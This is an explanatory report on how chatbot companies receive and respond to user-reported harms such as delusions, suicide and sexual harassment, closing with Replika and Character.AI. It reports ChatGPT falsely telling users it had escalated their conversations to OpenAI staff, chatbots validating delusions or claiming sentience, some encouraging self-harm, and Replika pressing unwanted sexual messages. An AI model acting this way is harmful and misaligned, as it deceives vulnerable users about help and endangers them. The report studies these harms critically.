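# How consumer chatbot companies have handled harms reported by their own users

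## What happens to a report when a chatbot harms its user?

A consumer chatbot is a program that the public can talk to in ordinary language. Most now run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies. A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is designed to help with any task. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, plays a friend, partner or fictional character. A mental-health chatbot offers support to people with psychological problems, whether or not its maker has sought approval for it as a medical device.

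Users do not keep to these categories. About one person in three has turned to an AI chatbot for emotional support, broadly defined, according to John Torous, a psychiatrist who spoke on the panel behind the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. Much of that support comes from products not sold for that purpose.

Some users and families describe delusions that grew over weeks of conversation, or a dependence the user could not break. Others report sexual harassment by a companion chatbot, and some families link a chatbot to a death. Psychiatric Times (2025) gathered examples of suicide, self-harm and psychosis. Users also complain about bad advice. One consumer complaint in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* involved instructions for feeding a puppy, and a sick dog. Torous told the panel that researchers have neither a list of the harms chatbots cause nor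 methods for measuring them, so a person with a bad experience has no standard name for it.

### Where a report can go

The most immediate way for a user to report harm is the report button inside the app. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users flag a message in the conversation or fill in a web form, and it asks for material that may break its terms of use or the law. Its Model Quality team may then review the reports and may add filters to stop ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources. This process does not commit OpenAI to a reply. The bigger problem is probably that users have to present an injury as a violation, when a chatbot can agree with someone's delusion for two weeks without obviously breaking any rule. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested the system and judged it below baseline expectations, according to MLex's *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child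 users, advocacy group warns*.

Some users try to report harm by telling the chatbot instead of using the report button. Allan Brooks, a Toronto man who had come to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, tried this. ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", Futurism reported. This was false, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the full conversation, found that ChatGPT had made such false statements repeatedly, according to Fortune (2025). In a similar complaint published by Gizmodo, a user in Pennsylvania described waiting for hours, with dangerously high blood pressure, for human staff whom ChatGPT was supposedly contacting every hour. Such reports never leave the conversation, and users who believe they have been received may not try to report the harm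 elsewhere.

An email to customer support reaches the company, but it may go into a queue meant for refunds and lost passwords. A message to the chief executive may reach someone who can change the product, but it may also go unopened. Some people never contact the company. A mother in Utah whose son was having a delusional breakdown did not contact OpenAI because she could not find a phone number.

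Only the company sees a report, whichever of these channels it comes through. In the UK and many other countries, the law requires reports to the government when a medicine or medical device harms someone. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, the computer scientist Reiter points out that chatbots have no comparable rule and that vendors treat user feedback as sensitive commercial data. The AI-specific laws that require incident reports cover only a narrow range of systems and harms.

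Users can also describe the harm publicly, in an app-store review or an online forum. Anyone can read a review, including the developer and the store, but a one-star rating about a user's breakdown looks much like one about a billing error. Forum readers are mostly other users. Michigan Public (2026) described a Discord group where people compare experiences with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Its moderators make clear that the group offers peer support and cannot replace therapy. Company staff may read these forums, but nobody requires them to.

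Journalists have more leverage because they can ask the company for comment before they publish a story. The company can still decline to answer, and OpenAI had not replied to Gizmodo when its article appeared. Published stories often end up in incident databases, which volunteers or international bodies compile largely from news. These databases have no power over the companies they list. The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) is an entry on Brooks's story, with a summary that an AI system wrote.

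Complaining to a regulator does very little to help the person who was harmed. In the United States, such complaints usually go to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency. Through a freedom-of-information request, Gizmodo obtained the 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC had received over roughly a year, many of them about problems such as cancelling a subscription. The FTC had removed identifying details, so the reporters could not check the stories. One person from Virginia asked for immediate contact from a human at OpenAI and escalation to its Trust & Safety leadership, although the complaint had gone to the FTC. The FTC tells consumers that it cannot resolve individual fraud reports. *How We Use and Share Your Data*, on an official portal for cross-border complaints, says that agencies may never open what people send. Regulators mostly use complaints to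 spot patterns and choose whom to investigate, which is a reasonable use of limited staff.

If the user mentions the chatbot, a doctor who treats them will write the episode down. The note stays in a confidential medical record unless a researcher searches for such cases, as Olsen and colleagues did in Danish psychiatric notes. A doctor may also publish a case report in a journal, but that takes months and depends on the doctor's interest.

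Only a lawsuit forces the company to respond. A defendant who ignores one can lose by default, and a court can order it to hand over internal documents. Brooks eventually sued as well. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic (flattering and agreeing with users at their expense), knowing this would cause depression and psychosis in some users. These are one side's claims, which a court has to test. Few people with a grievance have a lawyer, and a settlement can end a case before anyone has established the facts.

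### Why a report is not proof

In an invented case, a man starts talking to a chatbot late at night. He sleeps less and less, and after two weeks he believes that his neighbours are watching him. His sister reports it.

She has reported an adverse event, which is the drug safety term for any harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. The definition is deliberately broad because hardly anyone would report a harm if they had to establish its cause first.

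The sister cannot tell whether the chatbot caused the man's illness, and her letter would read the same either way. The chatbot may have agreed with each suspicion until a passing worry became a conviction. Or the sleeplessness may have come first, as the start of a manic episode, and the all-night conversations were a symptom. Psychosis has many possible triggers, including drugs and trauma, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025). Calling the chatbot a cause means claiming that the man would have stayed well without it, or at least become less ill.

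Now suppose that the company usually gets two such letters a month and this month gets twenty. That increase is a signal, which means evidence that the product may cause a certain harm, strong enough to investigate. It is not proof, because reports can rise tenfold while the risk to each user stays the same. Say the chatbot has 10 million users, it harms one in 100,000 of them each month, and 2% of those harmed report it. That makes 100 people harmed and two reports. The next month the number of users doubles, and a newspaper story about chatbots and delusions prompts 10% of those harmed to write in. At the same risk per user, 200 people are harmed and the company gets 20 reports.

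*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of AI incidents mixes up how readily people report, how many people use the system and how often use leads to harm. To separate these, an investigator needs the number of users (the "denominator" in drug safety), and for most chatbots only the company has a good figure. Databases that draw on news over-represent sudden, dramatic events in English, so a user who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot in Polish or Thai is much less likely to appear. They also make it easy to count one person several times. Brooks's case, for example, appears in several news articles, a database entry and a lawsuit.

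A small number of reports can mislead as badly as a large number. According to Michigan Public, OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. Based on the roughly 700 million weekly users the company claimed in 2025, that is about 490,000 people in a given week. The FTC received 93 complaints in a year, on all subjects and from one country. The two figures measure different things, since OpenAI's estimate includes signs of illness from any cause, and most of those people may have no complaint about ChatGPT. But the gap is wide enough that a low number of complaints should not be taken as evidence of safety.

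### Why the maker's stated purpose matters

If the sister had written about a drug, its maker would have been legally required to record and assess her letter. Most chatbot companies have no equivalent duty, mainly because of how the law defines medicines and medical devices. A chatbot cannot be a medicine because medicines work chemically. The nearest legal category is the medical device, which can include software, depending on what the software is for.

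Under US law, a product is a device if it is intended to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and devices, explains how it interprets this definition in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). It looks for the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling, which it can infer from the company's statements, the product's design or how the product reaches buyers. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, with no link to disease, does not meet the definition. The FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules for some low-risk functions that do meet it, such as a daily coping exercise for psychiatric patients.

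The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), tests whether mental-health software has a medical purpose and whether it does enough to count as a device. According to MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, an app that tracks anxiety levels has a medical purpose, but one that tracks an athlete's mental performance does not. An app can have a medical purpose even if its maker avoids naming illnesses. For example, an app for "low mood" has one if its adverts imply that people with diagnosable depression might use it. The regulator may also look at how people use the product.

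A company that offers a helpful assistant or a friend, and never mentions illness, will usually fall outside medical device regulation. The maker of an approved therapy device must report certain adverse events to the FDA, and doctors and patients may report them too. The maker of a companion chatbot has no such duty, even if a user types the same message into it. In Britain, too, makers of products that are not medical devices have no duty to monitor them for harm after release, which is known as post-market surveillance.

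Using a product's stated purpose to decide whether it is a medical device has some logic, because without a test like this, a kitchen scale used to weigh pills would count as one. The objection is that a company can avoid regulation by disclaiming a medical purpose. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that delegates at the February 2026 workshop thought a line such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" should not be enough to exempt a product, and that the decision should depend on what the product does and the risks it poses. They also thought that patients may move to general-purpose chatbots if only regulated products carry strict limits. To prevent this, they wanted unregulated language models to stop giving medical advice, which is hard to reconcile with how many people already use them for it.

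By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI, but none that used generative AI, which writes its own replies, MedTech Dive reported. In August 2026, the agency asked the public how it should assess generative AI devices and monitor them after release. Patients, providers and firms sent hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The FDA paper they were responding to, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes no policy. It also concerns devices, so it would not change how an assistant or companion that no one sells as treatment is regulated.

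### What to ask each company

Because no common duty exists, there is no common file showing what a chatbot company knew. In September 2025, even the FTC had to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they monitor their chatbots for negative effects before and after release, how they reduce those effects and what they tell users and parents. The FTC (2025) focused mainly on children and teenagers, and it used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. The orders also covered how the companies handle complaints, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

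We can simplify that inquiry and extend it to adults by asking every company how it found out about the harm, what it disclosed, and what it changed.

When a company learned of a problem matters as much as how it learned. A company that heard from its own users in March is in a different position from one that read about the problem in a newspaper in August. A count of distressed users means little unless the company also gives the total it was drawn from and explains how it decided who was distressed. A change may be a new model, an age limit or only a new sentence in the terms of use. A company's announcement of a change is weaker evidence than an outside test showing that the chatbot now behaves differently.

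## What harms have been reported, and did the chatbots cause them?

Researchers have gathered reports of chatbot harm from newspapers, psychiatric notes, consumer complaints and the chat logs of people who say a chatbot harmed them. The reports repeatedly describe delusions, suicidal crises and dependence. None of these collections can show how common the harms are, and most provide little evidence about whether chatbots caused them.

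It is easier to tell whether a chatbot caused some harms than others. If a companion chatbot sends someone an unwanted sexual message, the message itself is the harm, so the chatbot clearly caused it. The cause is nearly as clear when a chatbot gives bad instructions for feeding a puppy. It is much harder to establish for psychosis and suicide, because the chatbot is one possible influence among many in a person's life.

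### Cases in the news

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched Google News for articles that linked a particular person's psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. They kept 71 of the 214 articles they found. These describe only 36 cases, because several outlets often covered the same person.

The paper's main result is that 35 of the 61 articles with a clear outcome (57%) reported a suicide. The abstract calls these "cases", but they are articles, so a widely covered death counts several times. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. That difference probably reflects which stories about teenagers get published, and it is not evidence that teenagers are at greater risk.

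Lawsuits strongly affect which stories get reported. Chung and colleagues recorded whether there was legal action for 45 articles, and 42 of those mentioned a lawsuit. A lawsuit gives reporters a named family, a written complaint and often transcripts, none of which they get when a user slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot.

The articles also left out most of what a doctor would need to judge the cause. Only one of 61 relied mainly on police or medical documents, while 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots. More than half gave no information about the person's psychiatric history, and only four of the 71 mentioned an alternative explanation. A more thorough investigation, such as the one in which *The New York Times* counted nearly 50 crises among ChatGPT users, can establish that a crisis happened and what the chatbot wrote beforehand, but not what would have happened without the chatbot.

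The psychiatrist Allen Frances and his co-author Ramos looked for a wider range of harms in *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025; "iatrogenic" means caused by treatment). They searched academic databases and the press from November 2024 to July 2025, covering about 30 chatbots. They found Character.AI characters that posed as weight-loss coaches and promoted anorexia, hundreds of Replika users who reported unsolicited sexual advances, and a woman with a severe mental illness whom ChatGPT persuaded that she should stop taking her medication.

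Frances and Ramos don't say how many cases they collected, and they mix harms to real users with stress tests, in which a researcher poses as a user. In one test, a psychiatrist pretended to be a desperate 14-year-old boy, and several of the ten chatbots tested urged him to kill himself. This is alarming evidence about the chatbots, but no real boy was harmed. Frances and Ramos also mislabel at least one real case as a stress test. They describe someone "stress testing" Replika by announcing a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, but the BBC article they cite is about a real man who wanted to kill her. They call their collection anecdotal, and it is most useful as a list of harms to look for.

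### Cases in medical records

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. Since then, users and especially their relatives have been writing to him about it, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Olsen and colleagues, from his research group, then looked for cases in a place journalists cannot access.

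Researchers searched the records of 53,974 patients of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. Of more than 10 million notes, 181 notes on 126 patients contained a search term. Two of the researchers read these independently, settled their disagreements, and concluded that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidality or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five.

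Dividing the 38 cases by all 53,974 patients gives a rate of 0.07%, which is probably too low because nobody systematically asked these patients about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika or Gemini by name. Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. Dividing by the 126 patients instead could overstate the rate, since clinicians may be more likely to write down chatbot use that worries them.

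"Compatible with harm" is also a fairly loose standard. A patient could qualify because a chatbot had become the object of a delusion, and psychiatric patients have long had delusions about radios and televisions. Still, the study has an advantage over the press reports. Clinicians wrote these notes during ordinary care, and the records end three months before the first article in the collection by Chung and colleagues, so publicity can explain only part of what the notes contain.

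Doctors have also begun to publish individual cases. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with delusions of grandeur and hallucinated voices. Her parents had found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot, starting three months earlier. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had also had a cold, a low fever and a week of total insomnia, so her doctors had to look for a physical illness as well.

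In another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. Reports like these provide the closest thing to the evidence needed to judge whether a chatbot harmed a particular person, because a doctor can take a history and put events in order. (Drug safety has formal scales for such judgements.) But doctors publish the cases they find unusual, so the number of reports doesn't show how common these harms are. Doctors also may not know what the chatbot wrote. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that some patients admit to using a chatbot without disclosing what they told it.

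### What users and families report

Gizmodo's 93 FTC complaints concern only ChatGPT. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes a larger set of about 200, which also covers other companies, including xAI and Anthropic. Many are ordinary complaints about usage limits and absent customer support, and some came from people who had confused xAI with unrelated cryptocurrency services. FedScoop could not verify any of the complaints.

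A user wrote that after OpenAI abruptly withdrew the model GPT-4o, they shook uncontrollably and could not eat. Their psychiatrist, who had thought the model was helping them improve, had to change their medication. If the account is accurate, a company can harm a dependent user by taking a chatbot away, which makes it harder to fix a harmful product safely. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a classification of AI harms built from 18 months of Reddit posts, has separate categories for dependence and for grief over a discontinued companion. The researchers collected posts broadly to catch new harms early, so they also included many routine complaints about usability.

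Several voluntary registers collect such accounts. Anyone can propose an entry to the AI Incident Database by submitting a published report, and its editors decide whether the event qualifies and group reports of the same event. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to gather and sort news articles instead of relying on submissions. Neither register routinely examines medical records or interviews the person harmed. Both miss people whose experience nobody has written about, which is presumably most people harmed.

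The Human Line Project, a Canadian support group, collects reports from users and their relatives through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the forms submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. Removing duplicates and forms with too little detail left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. Pairs of clinicians judged that 102 of the 185 accounts described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those. Four of the second-hand accounts described a suicide.

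The clinicians worked from brief written accounts of people they had never met, and they agreed only moderately on who was delusional. The form may also have shaped what people wrote, because it includes questions for relatives about whether the person said the AI was conscious, alive or real, and whether the person withdrew from others. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common delusional theme, and isolation was the most common outcome.

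Much of the public alarm concerns people with no history of mental illness. Of the 185 reports, 32% mention an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The figure is 55% in reports people wrote about themselves and only 9% in reports by relatives. The relatives' form has no question about earlier diagnoses, so the 55% is the better guide, at least for people who report their own harm.

Relatives described a loss of insight much more often than users did. Morrin and colleagues suggest that one reason is that people who are still deluded are unlikely to fill in a form about it. They treat the whole dataset as an early signal and say it cannot establish prevalence or cause.

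### What the chat logs add

A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, which a form or a complaint can only describe from memory. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them, or whose families said so. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 3 to check each message against 28 descriptions of behaviour. On a sample that people also labelled, Gemini agreed with the majority of the human labellers 78% of the time.

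The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. The researchers manually checked every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%.

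Some of the paper's other figures are less reliable because they are inconsistent. The paper reports sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 70% in another, and gives the number of users who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot as both 15 and all 19. It also gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts, a third and 17%. The 17% figure is probably a mistake, since a caption gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which chatbots *discouraged* violence.

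The larger limitation is the lack of a comparison group. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, which is why all 19 users in the sample had delusional thoughts. The same analysis is needed for people who talked to ChatGPT just as much and stayed well. If ChatGPT flattered them equally, flattery alone could not explain who became ill, although it might still be dangerous for a vulnerable minority. The finding that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message has a similar problem. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both write such messages and stay longer.

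Other researchers have used the transcripts to test newer chatbots. *DelusionEval* (2026) split the logs of 18 users who reported delusional spirals into 677 conversation histories and looked at how current chatbots would reply. The chatbots still behaved in the ways associated with the spirals. Long histories matter because some users drift into delusion or crisis over days or weeks, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes, and a test with a single alarming message would miss that. Tests like these give good evidence about chatbots, but they cannot show how a person would have reacted to the new replies.

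These studies are also less independent than they look. The Human Line Project, a support group, supplied all the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed and was a major source of the chat logs. Anything unusual about the people who contact the group will therefore affect each study.

### How a chatbot could strengthen a delusion

The leading explanation is that the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's statements. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) calls this bidirectional belief amplification. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion.

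The loop begins in training, when people rate a chatbot's replies. They tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so the chatbot learns to agree. Suppose a user then mentions a suspicion about a colleague. The chatbot treats it as reasonable, which can feel to the user like confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider. The user's next message is more certain, and because the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, its replies become more certain too. A friend would probably object at some point, but the people most at risk may have few friends around. People with psychosis also tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

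To test whether such a loop was possible, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play users with varying levels of paranoia and another copy play the chatbot. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, each side's paranoia increased the other's. This is only a first demonstration, because no human took part and some of the chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the loop in real conversation logs from 19 users, a dataset nearly identical in size to the one described above. They compared two statistical models of when a message would be delusional. In the first, the user could influence the chatbot, and each side could influence its own later messages, but the chatbot could not influence the user. The second model also let the chatbot influence the user, and it fitted the logs much better.

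By their estimates, users had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker and lasted somewhat longer, though it also lost half its strength within one turn. The largest accumulated effect was the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, a delusional message from the chatbot roughly tripled the odds that its next message would also be delusional. If that is right, a company might do more good by getting a chatbot to abandon a bad line of conversation than by making it slightly less agreeable at the start.

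The better fit shows that the chatbot's messages help to predict what the user will write next. As Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, this does not prove causation, because something outside the conversation, such as a third night without sleep, could be influencing what the user writes. The measurements are also rough. About a third of the user messages that the software labelled delusional were not, according to the majority of human raters. The software also used the three preceding messages to classify each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. An experiment that deliberately exposed people to a delusion-encouraging chatbot would settle the question of causation, but it would be unethical.

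### Other explanations

People may seek out chatbots because they are already ill or in crisis, as the sleepless man in the invented case might have done. The Human Line Project's data fit this explanation about as well as they fit the opposite one, that chatbot use causes the illness. Isolation was the most common outcome in the reports, but companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, so many of these people may already have been lonely. The same doubt applies to two studies from OpenAI and MIT, cited by Dohnány and colleagues, which linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness and dependence, mainly among the most isolated participants.

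Some cases must also be coincidence. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness for the first time each year, which is in the range that population studies have found. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in 2025. At that rate, about 200,000 of them would develop psychosis in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many would have used it in the weeks before they became ill. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 5%, there would be 10,000 additional cases every year. None of the collections above could detect that increase, because a few hundred reports are compatible with both no effect and widespread serious harm.

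Timing might help to separate these possibilities. In most of the dated reports to the Human Line Project, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released an update that it later acknowledged had made ChatGPT excessively sycophantic, so the update may have contributed. But the project's form went online in August 2025, and people tend to report recent events. Press coverage and the number of users were also growing over those months. In Denmark, too, Østergaard thinks part of the rise in worrying notes came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

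A chatbot can also supply the content of a delusion without causing the illness. In 1919, a psychiatrist described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, but psychiatrists did not conclude that machines caused schizophrenia. Unlike a radio, a chatbot answers and can help the user elaborate the delusion. Even so, a better answer might not have helped, because contradicting a delusion often fails to change it.

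This is why many psychiatrists are wary of the term "AI psychosis". In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which does not assert a cause. They argue that a recognised diagnosis would prompt doctors to ask about chatbots more often and allow regulators to begin logging cases. But existing diagnoses can already record a chatbot as a trigger, and most of the reported cases involve delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis.

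Chatbots have probably made some people's delusions worse. In transcripts, they endorse delusional beliefs, sometimes thousands of times to the same person. This could plausibly do damage, and clinicians in Denmark and Britain have independently described patients who fit the pattern. It is much less certain that chatbots also cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, and the evidence that they cause suicide is weaker still. A chatbot that tells a 13-year-old she has supernatural powers needs fixing, whatever else contributed to her illness, and a company can do that before these questions are settled.

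### Evidence that chatbots help

Randomised trials assign chatbots by chance, so people in crisis seeking them out doesn't skew the results. The trials so far mostly point to a benefit. Moore and colleagues cite a trial of Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot, in American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms fell significantly more among people who used it than among those on a waiting list. Chung and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of trials of generative AI chatbots that found short-term reductions in depression and anxiety.

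Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is a weak test, because people on the list get nothing and know it. The kind of chatbot tested also matters. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, includes programs that follow a fixed decision tree. These programs cannot join in a user's delusion, so their safety record provides little evidence about ChatGPT. Østergaard says he is not impressed by the trials to date.

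Some evidence of benefit also comes from outside trials. Olsen and colleagues found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company, compared with 38 with possible harm. Other users say that a chatbot reduced their suicidal thoughts. These accounts have the same weaknesses as the accounts of harm, so it would be inconsistent to believe only one set.

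Chatbots could easily help most people a little and harm a few badly, and trials of the usual size would detect only the help. If 100 people use a chatbot in a trial and none of them becomes psychotic, the true risk could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a risk of one in 10,000 would take around 30,000 participants. The meta-analysis also found that many trials did not monitor adverse events systematically, so they would not have reliably recorded a case of psychosis.

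The companies could get closer to an answer because they often release an update to some users before others, which temporarily creates two similar groups that differ mainly in which version they have. Comparing signs of delusion or suicidal crisis in the two groups would show whether a more sycophantic model does more harm, and would cover more people than any support group or hospital could study. Outside researchers cannot make that comparison without the companies' data.

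## How did Replika and Character.AI respond to reports from their users?

Users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI have complained for years, and both companies eventually made drastic changes. Replika's maker removed erotic conversation almost overnight in February 2023, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors in November 2025. By then journalists and regulators had taken up the complaints, and several families had sued Character.AI, so it is hard to tell how much the users' own reports influenced these decisions.

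### What Replika's reviews showed

Luka, a company in San Francisco, released Replika in the main app stores in November 2017. Replika ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-3 for a time. Users name their chatbot, design its appearance and talk to it as a friend. Subscribers could make the chatbot a romantic partner, and Luka charged for sexual conversation. A flirtatious message to someone who had not paid could therefore work as an advertisement, whether or not Luka intended it.

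*AI-induced sexual harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) identified 800 reviews describing sexual harassment by the chatbot among 35,105 negative reviews of Replika in the Google Play store. About 22% of these reviewers wrote that the chatbot kept returning to sex after they had objected. About 13% mentioned unwanted requests to exchange photos, and about 11% felt that the chatbot was pushing them to pay for an upgrade. Some reviewers were minors, who expressed fear less often than adults but frequently described disgust.

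The 800 reviews are about 2.3% of the negative reviews, which doesn't show what share of users were affected. They are still fairly good evidence, because there is little doubt about what causes unwanted sexual messages.

Luka could have found these complaints without a reporting system, because they were on Replika's own store page, where Google lets developers answer each review. But Namvarpour and colleagues found that only 21 of the 800 reviews criticised the company, so a search for complaints about Luka's conduct would have missed nearly all of them. Many reviewers just called the AI "weird". One who did blame the company accused it of hypocrisy for promoting Replika as a romantic or sexual partner and later denying that this was the intention.

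In January 2023, the news site Vice reported that users were complaining of sexual advances from their Replikas. The company almost certainly knew about the problem by then. There is no public record of when its staff first noticed users' reviews or what they did about them.

### Italy's order and fine

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. Because a chatbot must process messages to answer them, the order effectively banned Replika there. The Garante cited press reports and reviews in the two main app stores, where users had complained about sexually inappropriate content.

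The Garante had to use data protection law because it does not regulate chatbot safety. Under European law, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as a contract with the user. Under Italian law, a child cannot enter into such a contract. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but did not check their age or block people who mentioned in conversation that they were minors. The Garante concluded that Luka had no valid basis for processing children's data.

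In April 2025, more than two years later, the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not properly identified a legal basis for processing personal data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice, and had no working age check even though it claimed to exclude minors. The decision did not address whether Replika's messages had injured anyone, or whether Luka should have stopped the chatbot from making unwanted advances to adults.

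### The removal of erotic chat

Within days of the Italian order, Replika users around the world noticed that their chatbots now changed the subject when they sent sexual messages. Some of these chatbots had flirted with them for months. Luka had added filters without warning its users.

Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder and then its chief executive, told Reuters in March 2023 that the decision had nothing to do with the Italian order or with pressure from investors. She said she felt a need to set safety and ethical standards. Her account may be true, since filters take time to build, but the timing makes it hard to rule out the order as a reason Luka acted when it did. Kuyda did not present the change as a response to the users who had complained in reviews.

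Many users were distraught. Some described the change as a rejection by a partner, others as a bereavement. Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that users felt their companion had become someone else. Those who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn the old chatbot and to think less of the new one.

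In late March, Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before 1 February 2023 could switch back to the version of Replika from the end of January. People who joined later got the filtered version. She acknowledged that the abrupt change had hurt people and that many had lost a relationship they valued.

A safety change can itself harm users who depend on a chatbot, as the withdrawal of GPT-4o apparently did. Nobody counted how many people the Replika filters protected or hurt, so we cannot say whether the change did more good than harm.

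Much of the distress was probably avoidable. The reviewers had complained about unwanted sexual messages, but Luka also removed those that other users wanted and had paid for. Turning sexual messages off by default and letting adults turn them on would have dealt with most of the complaints, though protecting children would still have required an age check. Luka could also have given users notice and introduced the change gradually.

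The reversal was also an odd compromise, because access to the old chatbot depended on when users had joined, which has little to do with who was at risk. A vulnerable adult could have it back if they had signed up in January, but not if they had signed up in March. Many reviewers had complained about the old version, so restoring it brought back the original fault for anyone who chose it.

### What Character.AI's founders knew

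Unlike Replika, Character.AI has users talk to characters mostly created by other users, including celebrities, cartoon figures and self-described therapists. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded its maker, Character Technologies, in 2021 and opened the website to the public in September 2022. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) gives figures of more than 20 million monthly users, 100 million characters and two billion minutes of chat a month, citing press reports and industry statistics.

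Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's founders knew about the dangers before they had any users. Both had worked at Google on LaMDA, a chatbot that the company declined to release. They also co-wrote a February 2022 paper on LaMDA that set out minimum safety objectives. Kentucky alleges that they launched Character.AI seven months later without completing the work needed to meet those objectives.

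Some of this evidence is weaker than the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint suggests. The complaint states that Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release". In the April 2023 interview it quotes, he only guessed that large companies worry about launching "products that can say anything" because they have more to lose, and said that a start-up could move faster. This shows that he knew chatbots were unpredictable and was in a hurry, but not that he expected one to encourage a child's suicide.

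### The Garcia lawsuit and the first safety measures

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character Technologies, its founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, on 22 October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of talking to Character.AI characters. She alleged that the app had caused his death.

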